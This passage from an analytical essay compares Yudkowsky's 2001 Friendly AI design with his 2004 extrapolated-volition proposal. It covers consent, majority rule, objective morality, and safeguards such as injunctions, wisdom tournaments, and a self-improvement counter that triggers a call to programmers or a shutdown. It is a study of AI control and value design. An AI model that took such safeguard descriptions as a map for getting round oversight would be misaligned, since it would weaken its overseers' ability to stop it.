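The 2004 proposal also leaves a gap in the AI's early life. Hibbard objected that the theory relies on a mature superintelligence to discover its values, without specifying what motivates the AI as it develops. He understood the Institute to think such values were unnecessary because the AI would be a non-sentient process. He doubted that this process could become intelligent without something like reinforcement learning, which needs values to reinforce, and noted that human brains and evolution both depend on it. Whether or not he was right about reinforcement,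 an AI too young to predict humanity's decisions still needs some basis for its own. In the 2001 design, it had what the programmers told it and a default morality, and the 2004 essay doesn't say what would replace them.

### Shared traits and whole people

In 2001, Yudkowsky thought of a human being as having three layers. The bottom layer consists of the complex traits that at least 99% of people share, unless they have a neurological disorder. The middle layer consists of abilities and the strengths of emotions, which vary along a bell curve. The top layer is personality, including beliefs and ideas picked up from others. He wanted the AI's values to rest on the lower two layers, without any of the programmers' personalities, and this was how he defined programmer independence, the aim that the finished AI's values shouldn't depend on who happened to build it.

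Yudkowsky imagined laying everyone's traits on top of one another. Selfishness nearly cancels out, because each person's selfishness favors someone different. Altruism builds up, because many people's altruism favors the same things. He compared selfishness to ordinary light and altruism to a laser. He used the comparison again in 2004, but applied it to people's wishes after the AI had extrapolated how people would grow up together.

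The 2004 proposal changed how the AI treats beliefs that most people hold because their culture taught them. In the 2001 design, these beliefs belong to the personality layer, and Yudkowsky didn't think anything in that layer would matter to the final result. In 2004, the AI includes them if people would keep them after learning more. That could bring in a widespread prejudice, but also moral ideas that people had to learn from one another, such as the wrongness of slavery. The 2001 design could recover those ideas only if they followed from traits that everyone shares.

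Yudkowsky had already proposed a form of majority rule in 2001. He described two children arguing over a candy bar. The boy says he should get all of it, and the girl says they should each get half. A compromise would give the boy three-quarters, which isn't fair. Yudkowsky argued that if 95% of humanity agrees that an even split is fair, their view wins, even if the other 5% each think it would be fairer to own the whole solar system. He thought compromise might settle other questions, but that a majority vote of humanity's shared traits should settle the most basic questions of fairness. In the 2004 proposal, people vote with everything they have become, not just their shared traits, so a majority could have much more varied reasons for outvoting the rest.

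Yudkowsky said he would like to know that his own choices had played a part in the extrapolation, because this would give him a sense of participation, but he guessed the procedure could work without it.

### Consent is no longer built in

Under the 2001 design's default morality, the AI would respect consent and fulfil people's requests. This morality was provisional, but it protected people while the AI was still learning. The AI could think freely about deeper moral principles, but its existing respect for consent would stop it from altering a programmer's brain to make the programmer agree with it.

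Yudkowsky expected this to lead to a "Sysop", a superintelligence that acts as an operating system for all the matter in human space. It would make killing or altering someone without permission as impossible as breaking a law of physics. One of his reasons was the danger of a "hell polis", a community with impregnable defenses whose rulers create countless conscious beings and torture them. A Sysop would step in as soon as anyone tried to abuse another sentient being.

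In 2004 Yudkowsky considered almost the same horror, a majority that would let anyone with computing power create and torture innocent beings, and refused to rule it out in advance. He had likewise refused in 2001 to let programmers decide whether there should be a Sysop, though he thought one would follow if the AI cared about people and his predictions were right. But the 2001 AI would have started with a morality that condemned the hell polis, while the 2004 AI would condemn it only if enough people's extrapolated volitions did.

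### One answer, several or none

In 2001, Yudkowsky hoped that the only thing programmers would decide was whether their AI was Friendly. If it was, it would be "the Friendly AI", the same one that any other successful team would have built. He called this the ideal, and set three requirements in case it proved impossible:

- The AI must agree with people at least as far as people agree with one another. For example, at least 95% of people would say that an AI shouldn't exterminate humanity to solve a mathematical problem.
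- Its morality must be at least as good as any that a living human could develop, even one whose mind had been copied into a computer and improved to superintelligence.
- Anything the design leaves undecided must matter much less to each person than what everyone gains, or else be too unpredictable to fight over.

The last requirement anticipates Yudkowsky's 2004 argument against fighting over the first procedure. But in 2004 he conceded that the programmers' choices would make "huge differences", and he no longer asked for those differences to be small compared with the shared benefit. He would accept any of several good endpoints, and admitted that there might not be one.

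Hibbard objected that even the new theory assumed a "final" state of the human future, whereas history suggests a process without an end. The criticism has some basis, since Yudkowsky wrote that the rewriting would settle on "final dynamics". But a decision rule can stay the same while the society using it keeps changing, and Yudkowsky didn't think humankind would use his procedure forever.

By 2004, Yudkowsky had also lost interest in objective morality. In 2001, he had defined this as a set of moral statements that anyone could prove without assuming any others, so that the meaning of life could be "explained to a rock". He didn't claim that such a morality existed, but he thought the probability was above zero, and he had based all his goals on the possibility for at least a year or two. So at the time he wanted an AI that could deal with the world whether or not objective morality existed.

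By 2004 Yudkowsky thought a single grand theory of morality was quite unlikely. If a moral argument were so clear that any open-minded person had to accept it, the extrapolated people would accept it too, and the AI would act on it without any special code. But if there were a true morality that people would reject even after learning everything relevant, an AI that followed their volitions would reject it as well. This would probably not have troubled him, since he thought that a morality can come only from human minds. Still, he had changed his estimate of the answer and also narrowed the question to moralities that humans would accept.

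### Left out or abandoned?

Several mechanisms from the 2001 design don't appear in the 2004 essay, but Yudkowsky hadn't necessarily abandoned them. He left out the whole technical side, which he said requires "like, actual math and stuff".

One of the missing mechanisms is the injunction, a precautionary rule that the AI follows because its own judgment might be faulty. Another is the wisdom tournament, in which the AI simulates a slower, more biased or misinformed version of itself to check whether it would still have acted well. Yudkowsky also wanted an AI to slow down if it started improving very quickly. In his example, an AI normally makes 1,000 improvements to itself a day. If it makes 50,000 without its programmers checking them, it stops improving itself and calls them. At 51,000 it saves its work and shuts down, and if that fails, an emergency routine shuts it down at 51,050.

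The young AI in the 2004 proposal also calls a programmer or shuts down, but only when its predictions of what people want become too chaotic. This check can't replace the counter, because an AI could improve dangerously fast while its predictions looked orderly. Nothing in the essay suggests that Yudkowsky thought the check could.

Yudkowsky's technical approach seems to have been changing, though. In 2001, he wanted Friendliness to survive buggy code, radiation errors and other damage. In 2004, he wanted an aim that stays exactly the same as the AI rewrites itself, and he listed self-modification that is merely probabilistic and keeps no fixed aim among the ways to wipe out humanity. By December 2005, Hibbard was responding to a plan to prove mathematically that an AI's main goal would never change, though the Institute hadn't published any details. He objected that, by Gödel's incompleteness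 theorem, any consistent formal system of the relevant kind leaves some true statements unproved, but that doesn't show that this particular statement would be one of them. These changes are compatible with keeping injunctions and tournaments as extra precautions, so it is unclear whether Yudkowsky kept either.

### Why he changed his mind

In 2004, Yudkowsky wrote that his younger self hadn't got the theory right on the first try, "not even close". He could still see the foundations of extrapolated volition in that work, though he sometimes couldn't guess what he had been thinking. He also said that he had known the mathematics but not the standard names, and had made up "silly names" because he was young. Some of the 2001 vocabulary may therefore have disappeared while the ideas behind it survived. For example, the correctable utility function he described in 2004 is roughly what external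 reference semantics were for. But the June post shows that he was changing ideas as well as names.

Yudkowsky explained most clearly why he abandoned built-in consent. He said he used to be a "protected memory" libertarian who ruled out even the smallest nonconsensual touch. The phrase comes from computing, where an operating system stops one program from changing another's memory. The Sysop would have protected people in much the same way. After learning more and thinking longer, he was no longer sure. If nobody could ever affect anyone else without consent, he wrote, "a hell of a lot of human nature goes kerplooey", and he didn't think everything lost would be bad. He advised humanity to take things slowly after superintelligence arrived.

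Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* got Yudkowsky thinking about volition, and it may also have raised the doubt. It describes communities of software minds. In his favorite passage, once a mind becomes self-aware, nobody can intervene in it without its consent. A citizen who goes insane may spend tens of thousands of years in pain, too damaged to ask for help or even to choose death. The narrator calls this the price of autonomy. Yudkowsky quoted the passage twice in 2001, the second time with his own questions in brackets. He asked how the citizens defined consent and why they hadn't authorized help in advance.

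At the time he regarded such cases as fine detail and expected that respect for each individual's volition would settle most of them. By 2004 they had become an argument against starting with individual volition. Infants and people with Alzheimer's disease, like the insane citizen, may be unable to want the help that others think they need. Yudkowsky didn't connect the two passages, but they raise the same problem.

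The best evidence for why Yudkowsky's design changed from a philosopher to an optimization process is *My Naturalistic Awakening*, where he credited the idea of an optimization process with changing his mind. He already had part of the idea in 2001, when he described a thermostat as steering a room toward a certain set of states. But he still hoped that an AI which absorbed its programmers' moral reasoning could continue it on their behalf. If an AI is above all something that steers, it makes sense to leave the moral reasoning to people and have the AI predict where that reasoning leads. This probably explains the change, but his 2008 recollection is weaker evidence than a reason given at the time. The 2004 essay doesn't mention shapers, so it doesn't explain why he had stopped using them.

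### "Valid", "good" and "mistaken"

Hibbard credited the new theory with removing an ambiguity in the Institute's earlier guidelines, which had relied on words like "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them. *Creating Friendly AI* was the background for those guidelines.

The term "valid" had caused trouble in 2001, when Yudkowsky used the rule that an effect can't be more valid than its cause. An AI that follows this rule can reject a goal that came from a typing error or a lie. But if it keeps tracing causes back, through its programmers and their upbringing to the evolution of life, it reaches chemicals that were neither valid nor invalid, and the rule then seems to make every goal invalid. Yudkowsky called the rule powerful but fundamentally flawed. He argued that a rule that eliminates everything also eliminates itself, along with any reason to apply it, but admitted he was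 "still slightly shaky on this part".

The 2004 proposal replaces these words with predictions about people. Fred's choice of box A is a mistake because he would change it if he knew where the diamond was. No one has to decide whether box B is good or his reasoning valid. The phrase "were more the people we wished we were" might bring the old words back, since it is hard to imagine becoming a better person without some idea of what "better" means.

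Taken literally, though, the phrase refers only to Fred's own idea of it. If Fred wishes he were more ruthless, and would still wish it after learning more, the AI should extrapolate a more ruthless Fred. Extrapolating a kinder one would mean using a standard of goodness other than Fred's. This reading therefore doesn't reintroduce the undefined words.

"Grown up" is more difficult. People change over fifty years in ways they would call growth and ways they would call decline. If Fred is likely to become bitter and stop caring about others as he ages, the AI needs to know whether to include that change in its extrapolation. It can ask the present Fred, who would call this decline. But the procedure also allows each improved Fred to revise the standards of the one before, and a Fred who has become slightly more callous may not mind becoming more so. The AI tracks how far its extrapolation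 has moved from the present Fred, which limits the damage but doesn't distinguish growth from decline.

The old words also come back in the programmers' tasks. Yudkowsky required them to write a "satisfactory" first definition of volition, to consider only definitions that "plausibly" ask what humanity wants, and perhaps to have a Last Judge check that the answer makes sense. He didn't define any of these terms. By his own argument, they fit better in instructions to people, because moral words make sense only to a mind with human emotions. But the people who approve the definition are then still using their own idea of what is good.
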